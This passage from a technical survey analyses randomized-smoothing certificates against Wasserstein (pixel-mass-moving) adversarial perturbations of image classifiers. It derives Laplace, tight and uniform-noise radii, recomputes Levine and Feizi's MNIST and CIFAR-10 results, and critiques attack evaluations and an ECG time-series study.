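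When many coordinates each get independent noise, their densities multiply, so the exponents add up. If the centre moves by a total of $\rho$ in L1 distance, the joint density changes by a factor of at most $e^{\rho/b}$, which is $e^{\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}$. Summing the density over any set of noise values gives the same limit for probabilities. For two centres $v$ and $v'$ at L1 distance $\rho$, and any outcome $A$,

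$$e^{-\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}\,P(v+\varepsilon\in A)\ \le\ P(v'+\varepsilon\in A)\ \le\ e^{\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}\,P(v+\varepsilon\in A).$$

With $\sigma=0.01$ and $\rho=0.002$, the factor is about 1.33. An outcome with a 10% probability before the move has a probability between 7.5% and 13.3% after it.

To get a certificate, let $A$ be the event that the base classifier returns a particular label. Suppose the top label has a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and the runner-up has $p_B$. The move can at worst divide $p_A$ by the factor and multiply $p_B$ by it, so the top label stays ahead whenever

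$$p_A\ \ge\ e^{2\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}\,p_B.$$

Lecuyer and colleagues published this certificate in 2019. They took the idea from differential privacy, which adds noise to published statistics so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record was included.

### From flows to images

Let $x$ be an image and $\tilde x$ an attacker's version of it, with $W_1(x,\tilde x)\le\rho$ under the L1 ground distance. The smoothed classifier applies a flow plan $\varepsilon$ of independent Laplace draws to each image, giving the noisy copies $\Delta(x,\varepsilon)$ and $\Delta(\tilde x,\varepsilon)$.

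By the minimal-flow lemma, some flow plan $\delta^*$ turns $x$ into $\tilde x$ and has an L1 norm of at most $\rho$. Flow plans are also additive, so applying $\delta^*$ and then the noise is the same as applying their sum:

$$\Delta(\tilde x,\varepsilon)=\Delta(\Delta(x,\delta^*),\varepsilon)=\Delta(x,\delta^*+\varepsilon).$$

For a fixed $x$, let $h(\eta)$ be the label that the base classifier gives to $\Delta(x,\eta)$. The votes on the original image are values of $h(\varepsilon)$, and the votes on the altered image are values of $h(\delta^*+\varepsilon)$. Both come from applying $h$ to Laplace noise, centred at $0$ for the original image and at $\delta^*$ for the altered one. These centres are at most $\rho$ apart in L1 distance, so the L1 theorem applies.

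Infinitely many flow plans lead to the same two-dimensional image, so the argument also requires the smoothed score to depend only on the image. This holds because the smoothed classifier receives the pixels of $\tilde x$ and adds noise to them without using $\delta^*$. Levine and Feizi check this in a slightly longer way, by writing every image as a flow plan $\delta_x$ applied to a uniformly grey reference image $u$ and showing that the average score over $\Delta(u,\delta_x+\varepsilon)$ is the same for every $\delta_x$ that represents $x$.

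To make a noisy copy of an image, the program draws one number for each pair of neighbouring pixels, subtracts it from one pixel and adds it to the other. Certifying the image therefore doesn't require computing a flow plan or solving a transport problem. A pixel away from the border belongs to four such pairs, so its noise has a standard deviation of $2\sigma$. The noise on neighbouring pixels is negatively correlated.

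### The theorem and the working formula

Levine and Feizi's theorem covers any image $x$ with a mass of 1. Write $\bar f_i(x)$ for the average score of label $i$ over the noisy copies. If

$$\bar f_i(x)\ \ge\ e^{2\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}\max_{j\ne i}\bar f_j(x),$$

then label $i$ still has the highest score for every image within a Wasserstein distance of $\rho$.

To avoid estimating a score for every rival, they count all the other labels as one rival with share $1-p$, where $p$ is the share of the top label. Solving for $\rho$ gives $\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ with the L1 ground distance. Dividing by $\sqrt2$ converts this to the L2 ground distance that the attacks use, and gives the working formula:

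$$R=\frac{\sigma}{4}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Treating all the other labels as one makes some radii smaller. If the top label gets 45% of the copies and no other label gets more than 10%, the theorem certifies a radius of $0.38\sigma$, but the working formula certifies nothing because $p$ is below one half.

In the theorem and the published tables, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the Laplace noise. However, Levine and Feizi write the noise as Laplace$(0,\sigma)$, and software libraries usually expect the scale $b$ in that position. A programmer who reimplements the method and passes $\sigma$ as the scale gets noise that is 1.41 times too wide. The certificates remain valid, but the base classifier has to handle more noise than the radius reflects.

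### Estimating the share from samples

Levine and Feizi estimate $p$ with Cohen and colleagues' procedure, but use fewer samples and a lower confidence level. They run the base classifier on 1,000 noisy copies of the image and pick the most common label. Then they draw 10,000 new copies, count how many get that label, and compute a lower limit on $p$ that holds with 95% confidence. Reusing the first batch could overestimate $p$, because the label may have been the most common there partly by chance.

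The lower limit comes from a one-sided confidence interval for a binomial proportion. It is the value of $p$ at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. The procedure abstains unless this limit is above one half, so a label needs about 5,083 of the 10,000 votes to get a radius.

Predicting a label without a radius uses 10,000 noisy copies of the image and a different test, which checks whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between the two most common labels. If it could, as with a split of 5,050 to 4,950, the procedure abstains. A split of 5,200 to 4,800 is uneven enough for it to return the more common label.

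The sample size also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit on $p$ is 0.9997 and the radius is $2.03\sigma$. Ten times as many copies would raise this maximum by about $0.58\sigma$. The confidence level affects the radius less. At the 99.9% that Cohen and colleagues used, the maximum with 10,000 copies would be $1.82\sigma$. But at 95%, each certified radius has up to a 5% chance of being too large, which is a weak guarantee for a method meant to replace empirical testing.

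*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) reuses the same procedure but adds Gaussian noise to a latent code, a short list of numbers that a generator network turns into an altered image. As with flows, the classifier receives only the resulting image.

### A worked example

In an image of a handwritten 7 whose pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and add up to 100, one percent of the mass is the value of one white pixel. Noise with $\sigma=0.01$ therefore has a standard deviation of 1 on each flow and 2 on each interior pixel, which is twice the range from black to white. About half of the black background turns negative, and many pixels become far brighter than white.

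Suppose the base classifier nevertheless labels most of the first 1,000 copies "7", and then 9,700 of the next 10,000. The 95% lower limit on $p$ is 0.967, so the radius is

$$R=\frac{0.01}{4}\,\ln\frac{0.967}{0.033}\approx 0.0084.$$

An attacker can therefore move 84% of a white pixel's brightness by one pixel, or 42% of it by two pixels, without changing the label.

The proof covers moving all of a white pixel's mass to its right-hand neighbour, even though the resulting Wasserstein distance of 0.01 is just outside the stated radius. Before division by $\sqrt2$, the radius is 0.0119 with the L1 ground distance, and a move along a row has the same length under L1 and L2. Moving the mass to a diagonal neighbour gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.02 with the L1 ground distance, which the certificate doesn't cover.

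### Colour images and training

For a colour image, the method draws separate noise for the flows in the red, green and blue channels, with the same $\sigma$ for all three. Because mass stays within its channel, W1 is the smallest total L1 norm of the three flow plans, and the same proof applies.

Like Cohen and colleagues, Levine and Feizi train the base classifier on noisy images, with the same type and amount of noise that they use for certification. In each epoch (one pass through the training data), each image gets a single draw of noise, which all 128 images in a batch share to save computation. They use the network architectures of Wong and colleagues and train for 200 epochs on MNIST. The published settings for CIFAR-10 are inconsistent, since they also list 200 epochs but give a learning-rate schedule that runs to epoch 400.

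Levine and Feizi did not combine smoothing with adversarial training. They call the combination a promising next step but warn that it would take a lot of computation, because the Wasserstein attack and adversarial training of a smoothed classifier are each computationally intensive.

### A sharper formula for the same noise

The 2019 argument allows the top label's share to shrink and its rivals' combined share to grow, both by the largest possible factor. These cannot both happen, because the shares must add up to 1. With $p=0.9$ and a factor of 2, the argument allows the top label to fall to 45% while its rivals rise to 20%. That leaves 35% of the copies with no label, whereas the top label must have 80% if its rivals have 20%.

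Fixing this takes one line. Before the move, the rivals together have a share of $1-p$, and afterwards they have at most $e^{\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}(1-p)$. As long as that is below one half, the top label keeps its majority. Solving for $\rho$ and dividing by $\sqrt2$ as before gives

$$R_{\text{tight}}=\frac{\sigma}{2}\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

Teng and colleagues published this bound for L1 distance in 2019. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues derived it again in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) by minimizing over all possible base classifiers. The bound exceeds the older radius by $\frac{\sigma}{4}\ln\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$, which is never negative because $p(1-p)$ is at most one quarter. For the handwritten 7, the radius rises from 0.0084 to 0.0136. Only the final formula changes, so the improvement requires no retraining or new samples.

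How much this adds to certified accuracy depends on how many images have a large $p$. In pixel space, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists 60.4% for the tight bound and 55.7% for the older one on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5. (At a radius of 2.0 the older bound is slightly ahead in the same table. That is impossible for the same classifier and samples, so the two rows probably come from different runs.)

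"Tight" means that no larger radius is valid for every base classifier with the same $p$. The worst-case base classifier depends on a single flow coordinate and switches to the rival label when the noise there exceeds a threshold. Such a classifier can exist for a single row of pixels, where the image determines every flow, but not for two-dimensional images, because adding a circulation changes the flow without changing the image, and the base classifier receives only the image. So even the tight formula is somewhat pessimistic for two-dimensional images, though how much larger the true radius is remains to be worked out.

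### Uniform noise

Better choices than Laplace noise are known for L1 distance. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) concluded that to get the largest radii for L1, the noise should have cube-shaped level sets, meaning that the points of equal density form a cube. The simplest example is independent uniform noise between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ on every coordinate.

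The certificate, which Lee and colleagues had published in 2019, follows from the overlap of two cubes. The noisy copies of the original fill a cube with sides of length $2\lambda$, and those of the altered input fill an identical cube shifted by $\delta$. At most $\|\delta\|_1/(2\lambda)$ of the first cube's volume lies outside the second, so the top label can lose at most that share of the votes. It keeps its majority up to an L1 distance of $2\lambda(p-\tfrac12)$.

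This transfers to flows without any difficulty. The proof for images uses only the fact that the noise adds to the flows, so any additive noise with an L1 certificate will do. The standard deviation of the uniform noise is $\lambda/\sqrt3$. After division by $\sqrt2$, the radius in flow space is

$$R_{\text{uniform}}=\sqrt6\,\sigma\,(p-\tfrac12).$$

The next table compares the three formulas at equal $\sigma$, with radii as multiples of $\sigma$ for the L2 ground distance.

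| Lower limit on $p$ | Laplace, 2019 formula | Laplace, tight formula | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.96 | 1.20 |
| 0.9997 | 2.03 | 3.71 | 1.22 |

Uniform noise gives a larger radius than tight Laplace until $p$ reaches about 0.94, and a smaller one after that. With uniform noise the radius cannot exceed $1.22\sigma$, even if every copy gets the same label, so certifying a large radius requires a larger $\sigma$.

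The table uses the same $p$ for both kinds of noise, but the base classifier need not reach the same $p$ under both. Yang and colleagues report that uniform noise did much better in pixel space, with 59% certified accuracy against 39% for tight Laplace on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 1.0. Some of that advantage could disappear in flow space, because an interior pixel receives the sum of four draws, and uniform and Laplace noise look much more alike after summing. If networks learn better from uniform pixel noise because of the shape of its distribution, they would gain less from uniform flow noise.

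### Does splitting noise transfer?

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) later improved L1 certificates with non-additive noise. For each pixel, the method picks a random split point between 0 and $2\lambda$, with $\lambda$ at least one half. A split point below 1 cuts the range from black (0) to white (1) in two, and the method replaces the pixel's value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. With a split at 0.4, a pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.2 and a pixel of 0.9 becomes 0.7. If the split point is above 1, the pixel becomes 0.5 whatever its original value. For $\lambda$ below one half, the method cuts the range at several evenly spaced points.

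Two images produce the same noisy copy unless a split point falls between their values at some pixel. At pixel $i$, this happens with probability $|\delta_i|/2\lambda$. The probability that the noisy copies differ is therefore at most the sum over pixels, $\|\delta\|_1/2\lambda$, which is the same bound as for uniform noise.

That sum is a valid limit even if the split points depend on one another, so a single random number can set all of them. The 2021 method adds a fixed offset for each pixel to one shared number and wraps the result around at $2\lambda$. Because image files have only 256 brightness levels, there are few distinct cases, and the program can check every one. The certificate is then exact, with no confidence level and no sampling limit. At the largest noise level tested, certification took 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13.44 seconds for uniform noise with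 100,000 copies.

Additive uniform noise doesn't allow this shortcut. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample with two pixels that always receive the same noise. The base classifier checks whether the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The shared noise cancels out of that comparison, so an image with values 0.8 and 0.2 always passes and one with 0.6 and 0.4 never does. The share of noisy samples that pass therefore falls from 1 to 0 between two images whose L1 distance is 0.4, while a valid certificate would limit the change to 0.4.

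Splitting flows instead of pixels works for a single row of pixels, because each image has exactly one flow plan from a fixed reference. For a row with the same total brightness as the handwritten 7, the running totals have 25,500 possible brightness steps. With $\sigma=0.01$, about 880 evaluations would replace the 11,000 random ones and give an exact answer.

In two dimensions it fails, because the noisy copies depend on which flow plan represents the image. For example, a uniformly grey image of two by two pixels, with itself as the reference, has a flow plan in which every flow is zero. If all four flows are cut at the same points, 0.2 apart, the noise with that plan changes the top-left pixel by up to 0.2. A circulation of 0.05 around the loop represents the same image, but with this second plan the top-left pixel never changes by more than 0.1. A base classifier that checks for changes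 above 0.1 would therefore vote differently on the same image depending on the plan.

One remedy is to fix a rule that assigns a single flow plan to each image. The smoothed score then depends only on the image, but the plans for two similar images may be much farther apart than their Wasserstein distance. For example, a rule might send all horizontal flow along the rows to a middle column and allow vertical flow only there. Moving mass down by one pixel at the right-hand edge of an MNIST image then changes 29 flows instead of one, so the certified radius must be divided by 29. Rules that spread each flow over many routes do better, but none avoids the problem entirely. Any such rule is an embedding of W1 into L1, and the theorems of Gartland and Ostrovskii show that its distortion must grow with the size of the image.

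The other remedy is to draw the split points independently and to cut the whole number line instead of a limited range. This removes the dependence on the flow plan, but it also removes everything new about the method, because the midpoint of a randomly placed interval around a number is that number plus uniform noise. Splitting noise was better in pixel space because of its shared random number and its single "no information" value, and these are the features that conflict with circulations.

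No published work seems to have tried uniform or splitting noise on image flows. The 2021 paper mentions Wasserstein attacks only in a footnote and tests its method on L1 changes to pixels. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* adapts flow-space smoothing to heartbeat recordings, where splitting noise would fit well, but it keeps Laplace noise and the 2019 formula, and finds only limited accuracy gains. Wegel and colleagues use flows without noise. The tight Laplace formula and uniform noise are easy to adopt, so they probably remain untested because there has been little work on this threat model.

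### Images that cannot exist

Like the simpler verification method of Wegel and colleagues, the smoothing certificate covers impossible changes, which leave pixels negative or brighter than white. It still holds when only legal images are allowed, but its radius may be smaller than necessary. Wegel and colleagues point out that a random flow plan on a 28-by-28 grid almost never produces a legal image.

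The certificate's wide coverage is occasionally useful. The exact attacks of Wu and colleagues tend to push pixels above white before a final correction, and the certificate also covers the uncorrected images if they are within the radius. It doesn't cover an image that lost mass through clamping, unless the attacker normalises it again and the result is still close enough to the original.

In pixel space, L1 certificates become considerably larger when they take into account that every pixel must lie between 0 and 1. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, derived formulas that do this without changing the classifier or the noise. Flows would need a new derivation, because each pixel has its own limits, while each limit in flow space involves up to four flows at once.

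## The certified radii and what limits them

Levine and Feizi tested flow-space smoothing at seven noise levels on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. The largest median certified radius was 0.0132 on MNIST and 0.000223 on CIFAR-10. At the noise levels that gave these radii, at least half of the test images are labeled correctly, with a proof that an attacker can't change the label by moving 1.32% of the image's mass one pixel on MNIST, or 0.022% on CIFAR-10.

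In the table, base accuracy is the share of single noisy copies that the base classifier labels correctly, and smoothed accuracy is the share of test images that the vote labels correctly. N/A means fewer than half of the images get a certificate for the correct label.

| Dataset | σ | Base accuracy (%) | Smoothed accuracy (%) | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 97.94 | 98.71 | 0.0101 |
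| MNIST | 0.01 | 94.95 | 97.98 | 0.0132 |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 79.72 | 93.99 | 0.0095 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 43.67 | 74.22 | 0 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 30.26 | 49.41 | 0 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 25.13 | 31.80 | N/A |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 22.67 | 22.58 | N/A |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 86.02 | 87.01 | 0.000101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 82.08 | 83.39 | 0.000179 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 75.46 | 77.57 | 0.000223 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 65.12 | 68.75 | 0.000209 |
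| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 57.03 | 61.65 | 0.000127 |

On both datasets, the certified radius first rises and then falls as the noise level σ increases. The radius is σ times a factor that depends on the top label's share of the votes, and more noise lowers that share. On MNIST, doubling σ from 0.005 to 0.01 cuts the factor from 2.02 to 1.32, so the radius grows by 31%. Doubling σ again to 0.02 cuts the factor to 0.48, so the radius shrinks by 28%.

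Obtaining the guarantee lowers accuracy by about one percentage point on MNIST, where an ordinary network reaches 98.9%, and by about 17 points on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network with the same architecture reaches about 95%. Voting also corrects fewer mistakes on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.02 it raises MNIST accuracy from 80% to 94%, but at the best CIFAR-10 setting it adds only two points, probably because the network misclassifies nearly every noisy copy of many images, which a vote can't correct.

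The zeros on MNIST come partly from the working formula, which gives no certificate unless the correct label gets more than half of the votes. At σ = 0.05 the smoothed classifier is right on 74% of digits, but on many of them the correct label wins with less than half. The theorem itself compares the top label only with the runner-up. If the correct label on a typical digit got three times as many votes as the runner-up, the theorem would give a radius of about 0.0137, slightly above the best one in the table. Levine and Feizi do not publish the vote shares, so we can't tell from the table whether this happens.

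### What the radii mean in brightness

Shifting a whole image by one pixel moves it a Wasserstein distance of 1.0, which is 76 times the best certified radius on MNIST and about 4,500 times the best on CIFAR-10. The smallest natural change that Hu and colleagues measured on MNIST, a blur three pixels wide, moves an image 0.3, which is still 23 times the best MNIST radius.

The MNIST radius is 59 times the CIFAR-10 radius, but most of that difference comes from dividing each image by its total brightness. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an average digit adds up to about 102 and an average CIFAR-10 photograph to about 1,454. These totals follow from the mean pixel values commonly used to preprocess the datasets, which are 0.1307 for MNIST and 0.4914, 0.4822 and 0.4465 for the three colour channels of CIFAR-10. Multiplying the totals by the radii shows that an attacker can move 1.35 units of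 brightness by one pixel on MNIST and 0.32 on CIFAR-10, where one unit is the full value of a white pixel in a digit or the full range of one colour value in a photograph.

In these units the ratio is about 4, so normalisation accounts for a factor of 14. The calculation is approximate because it multiplies a median radius by an average total, and total brightness varies between images. A thin "1" has much less of it than a "0", so the same radius lets an attacker move less brightness in the "1".

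The remaining factor of 4 arises because the CIFAR-10 network tolerates less noise. At the best settings, the noise on each flow has a standard deviation of 1.02 brightness units for an average MNIST digit and 0.29 for an average CIFAR-10 photograph. With noise of about 1 unit, the MNIST base classifier is right on 95% of noisy copies. The CIFAR-10 base classifier is right on 65% at 0.73 units and 57% at 1.45 units. This is expected, since small colour photographs are harder to classify even without noise.

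### What sampling and the formula cost

Part of the limit comes from the number of noisy copies. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a paper that certifies perceptual hashes (short fingerprints that software uses to recognise known images), gives the lower limit on $p$ as a quantile of a beta distribution. When all $N$ copies agree and the confidence level is $1-\alpha$, the formula simplifies to

$$\underline p=\alpha^{1/N}.$$

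With 10,000 copies and 95% confidence, this caps the radius at $2.03\sigma$. At the lowest noise, the cap is 0.0101 on MNIST and 0.000101 on CIFAR-10, which are exactly the medians in the table. One misclassified copy per image would have lowered them to 0.0096 and 0.000096. The classifier therefore labeled all 10,000 copies correctly for at least half of the images in each dataset at that noise level, and the published radius depends more on the sample size than on the classifier.

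Inverting the working formula at each of the other medians gives the lower limit on $p$ for the median image. Putting that limit into the tight formula for Laplace noise gives the median radius that the same votes could have certified. This radius is exact up to rounding, because both formulas increase with $p$ and so rank the images in the same order. Everything in the next table except σ is calculated from the published medians.

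| Dataset | σ | Published radius divided by σ | Lower limit on $p$ | Radius with the tight formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 2.02 | 0.9997 | 0.0186 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 1.32 | 0.995 | 0.0230 |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.870 | 0.0135 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 2.02 | 0.9997 | 0.000186 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 1.79 | 0.9992 | 0.000323 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 1.12 | 0.989 | 0.000378 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.42 | 0.842 | 0.000288 |
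| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.624 | 0.000143 |

The best radius rises by about 70% on both datasets, to 0.023 and 0.00038, without running any network again. The best noise level stays the same. Levine and Feizi tried only a few values of σ, each at least double the last, so a value in between might give a slightly larger radius.

More sampling would help much less. At the best MNIST setting, a lower limit of 0.995 corresponds to about 39 dissenting votes out of 10,000. If that is also the true share, an unlimited number of copies would raise the published radius from 0.0132 to only 0.0139. A tenth as many copies would still give about 0.0117. Requiring 99.9% confidence, as Cohen and colleagues did, instead of 95% would make the guarantee much firmer and lower the radius only slightly, to about 0.0127. The sample size does matter at σ = 0.005, where ten times as many copies could raise the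 radius to at most 0.0130 under the 2019 formula.

Sampling is a bigger problem for large networks, and several papers from 2026 try to avoid it. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. It instead trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then calibrates the predictions once so that the resulting radii hold with high probability.

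*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses one copy for a certificate instead of 1,950, though finding the label still takes 50. It guarantees that, on average over future inputs, at most 5% will be approved even though an attacker has changed their prediction, but it no longer gives a guarantee for each individual input. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, certified accuracy falls from 56% to 49% at an L2 radius of 0.14. The loss grows with the radius, and at 0.75 the paper lists no certificates for its method, while ordinary smoothing still certifies 41%.

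Such methods could make flow-space smoothing practical on large images. They would hardly enlarge the radii above, because at the best noise levels sampling error reduces them by only about 5%.

### How much noise the network can take

The main limit is the base classifier's accuracy on noisy images. Certifying a barely visible one-pixel shift requires a σ of at least 0.27, even with the tight formula and 10,000 unanimous votes, and that much noise erases most of the digit. Even at σ = 0.2, the MNIST base classifier is right on only 25% of noisy copies, so a unanimous vote is practically impossible.

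A better network might tolerate more noise. Levine and Feizi's MNIST network has only two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer of 100 units. Their CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18, which is small by current standards. They trained both on noisy images, but neither network had a separate denoising step.

For L2 certificates, a denoising step and a larger network do help. One pipeline in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* removes noise from the image with a diffusion model, then classifies it with a large vision transformer. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.75, ordinary smoothing certifies 48% of images with this pipeline and 41% with a ResNet-50. The transformer pipeline also used 10,000 noisy copies of each image instead of 2,000, so the network may not account for the whole gain.

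Nobody seems to have tried this with flow noise. A denoiser built for independent Gaussian noise would probably need retraining, because flow noise is negatively correlated between neighbouring pixels. That correlation might make the noise easier to remove, since neighbouring pixels gain whatever one pixel loses.

### Attacks on the smoothed classifier

Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed classifier with Wong and colleagues' projected Sinkhorn attack. A majority vote has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to an image usually changes none of the votes. They therefore used the gradient of a softer version, which averages the base classifier's probabilities over 128 noisy copies. After each step they took the actual majority vote over 10,000 noisy copies, and the attack succeeded once that vote gave a wrong label or abstained. Attacking one digit can take up to 200 steps, or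 about two million runs of the base classifier. On CIFAR-10, where the attack allows 400 steps, they tested only 1,000 images.

They describe the resulting accuracy as a lower bound, since abstentions count as failures and each new random vote gives the attack another chance. This is right for the attack they ran, but a stronger attack could push the accuracy lower, so the measured accuracy is still more like an upper bound on the classifier's true robustness.

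Under this attack, the smoothed classifier did much better than an ordinary network on both datasets. At every radius on MNIST, it also beat a network that rounds each pixel to black or white and one with certificates for L-infinity. For small perturbations, it beat every defense available at the time. The adversarially trained network of Wong and colleagues did better at large radii on MNIST and was also more robust on CIFAR-10.

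The comparison with adversarial training is hard to trust because the adversarially trained network was tested with projected Sinkhorn, the same attack it had trained on. Stronger attacks later cut that network's accuracy on MNIST to 0.6% at a radius of 0.5. The smoothed classifier did not train on projected Sinkhorn, so its accuracy should not be inflated in the same way. It might be the more accurate of the two under an exact attack, but no one has published that comparison.

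### How large is the gap between proof and attack?

Levine and Feizi report that the median radius their MNIST classifier withstood under attack was two orders of magnitude larger than the median radius they could certify. That would put the median radius under attack near 1.3. They conclude that the field needs better certificates and stronger attacks.

The test could not have shown a small gap between the certified radius and the radius at which attacks succeed, because the search starts well above the certified radius. For each digit, Wong and colleagues start at a radius of 0.3 and increase it by 10% every ten steps, up to about 2. Even a classifier that failed on every digit at the starting radius would have a median radius of 0.3, which is 23 times the certified 0.0132. On CIFAR-10 the search starts at 0.001, which is 4.5 times the certified radius.

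The recorded radius also overstates how far the image moved, because projected Sinkhorn leaves much of its budget unused. When Wu and colleagues tested its projection on a pair of random images with a budget of 0.5, the exact distances were between 0.267 and 0.437. At the low end of that range, a recorded radius of 1.3 would correspond to a real distance of about 0.7. The attack is also likely to be weak because projected Sinkhorn uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and with 128 noisy copies the sign of a small gradient is nearly random.

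Neither Hu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested a smoothed classifier, and there seems to be no later evaluation with a stronger attack. Their results for other networks give some idea of what such an evaluation might show. In the next table, the median radius under attack is the radius at which accuracy falls to 50%. The ranges come from the published accuracies above and below 50%.

| Quantity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
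|---|---|---|
| Smoothed classifier, published median certified radius | 0.0132 | 0.000223 |
| Smoothed classifier, same votes with the tight formula | 0.0230 | 0.000378 |
| Ordinary network, median radius under projected Sinkhorn | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Ordinary network, median radius under dual projection | 0.1 to 0.2 | below 0.001 |
| Network trained with Frank-Wolfe, median radius under the strongest of three attacks | above 0.5 | above 0.005 |

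On MNIST, switching to the exact attack lowers the ordinary network's median by a factor of about 3.5. The attack of Hu and colleagues lowered the average radius needed to fool an ordinary network by nearly the same factor. If the smoothed classifier's median also fell by this factor, from 1.3 to about 0.4, it would still be some 30 times the published certificate and 16 times the tight one. This is only a guess, because the adversarially trained MNIST network's median fell by a much larger factor and smoothing changes the gradients that attacks use.

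The CIFAR-10 results are more encouraging than those on MNIST. An exact attack reduces an ordinary network to 30% accuracy at a radius of 0.001, which is only 4.5 times the published certified radius and 2.6 times the radius of 0.00038 from the tight formula. A certificate at 0.00038 therefore covers a good part of the range in which an undefended network starts to fail. On MNIST, an ordinary network still classifies 63% of digits correctly under the exact attack at a radius of 0.1, so the certificate covers only changes that probably wouldn't cause errors on most digits even without the defense.

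Part of the gap comes from known slack in the proof. Against an attacker who moves mass only along rows and columns, the division by $\sqrt2$ is unnecessary, and the tight formula certifies about 0.033 on MNIST. The certificate must also hold for the worst possible base classifier with the same vote share, and a trained network is unlikely to be that classifier. Closing the rest of the gap would require either a proof that uses more information about the network or an attack that finds much closer adversarial examples.

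### Heartbeat recordings

A recording of one signal over time is like a single row of pixels, so it has no circulations, and the L1 and L2 ground distances are identical. If two-dimensional geometry were the main obstacle, flow-space smoothing should do noticeably better on such recordings than on images.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* tested smoothing on electrocardiograms, using four kinds of neural network. The three datasets in its main results are small, with 100 training recordings in ECG200, 500 in ECG5000 and 23 in ECGFiveDays. Without smoothing, the study's own Wasserstein attack succeeded on up to 62% of recordings in ECG200, 100% in ECG5000 and 74% in ECGFiveDays.

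To measure certified accuracy, the study used σ = 0.01 and averaged the network's scores over 100 noisy copies. It reports that certified accuracy is as high as 100% at radii below 0.01 and declines until the radius reaches 0.1. The listed networks have ordinary accuracies of 83% to 99.3%, so the 100% may be a share of only the recordings that the network already classified correctly.

The larger radii are not valid certificates. The study describes no confidence limit and apparently treats the average score as exact. Even if all 100 copies agree, the 95% lower limit on $p$ is only 0.970, which supports a radius of about 0.012 at this noise level. Certifying a radius of 0.1 would require the correct label's score to be within about $5\times10^{-13}$ of 1, which a sample of 100 cannot establish. A score that the computer rounds to exactly 1 would pass the test at any radius.

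A second experiment used ten times as much noise, σ = 0.1, on recordings that the attack had already altered successfully. The unsmoothed network misclassified all of these, so every correct answer was a gain. Smoothing recovered some recordings when the Wasserstein distance was small, but the gain levelled off at a distance of about 0.06. When the attack could change single points by up to 0.2 instead of 0.1, smoothing recovered very few recordings at any distance. The attack targeted the unsmoothed network, and smoothing would probably recover even fewer recordings if the attack targeted the smoothed classifier.

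The noise level may explain much of this. If a recording of 96 points has a total mass of 1, as the theorem requires, an average point holds about 0.01. Each interior point sends mass to one neighbour and receives it from the other, so σ = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 to its mass. A longer stretch exchanges mass only at its two ends, so its total mass gets the same amount of noise. This noise is larger than the average mass of any stretch shorter than 14 points, and a sharp feature in a heartbeat can easily be shorter than that.

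The units are not entirely clear. The study gives an example with a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 in which a single point changes by 0.2. This would be impossible if both were measured on the same scale, because a point can change by 0.2 only if at least 0.2 of mass moves one step. Most likely, the study normalised the recordings for the Wasserstein distance but measured changes to single points on the original scale.

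Training also affects the certified radii. The study takes its network designs from an earlier review of time-series classification and does not describe training on noisy recordings. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* shows that certified accuracy on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet drops sharply without noise in training. With only 23 to 500 training recordings, even a network trained on noise might not learn to classify noisy recordings correctly.

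The study concludes that time series need their own flow representation. Simpler changes to try first would be training the networks on noisy recordings, drawing 10,000 copies instead of 100, and using the tight formula, which is exact for a single row.

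## Comparison with certificates for Lp norms

Moving a small amount of mass a short distance changes the pixel values only slightly, so any certificate for an Lp norm also gives a Wasserstein certificate. Ordinary smoothing in pixel space can therefore certify a Wasserstein radius without flows, and adding noise to flows is useful only if it certifies a larger one.

### Converting between pixel changes and moved mass

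Write $e_i$ for an image with a mass of 1 on pixel $i$ and nothing elsewhere. Moving mass from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$ subtracts it from one and adds it to the other, so a transport plan changes the image by

$$x'-x=\sum_{i\ne j}\Pi_{ij}\,(e_j-e_i).$$

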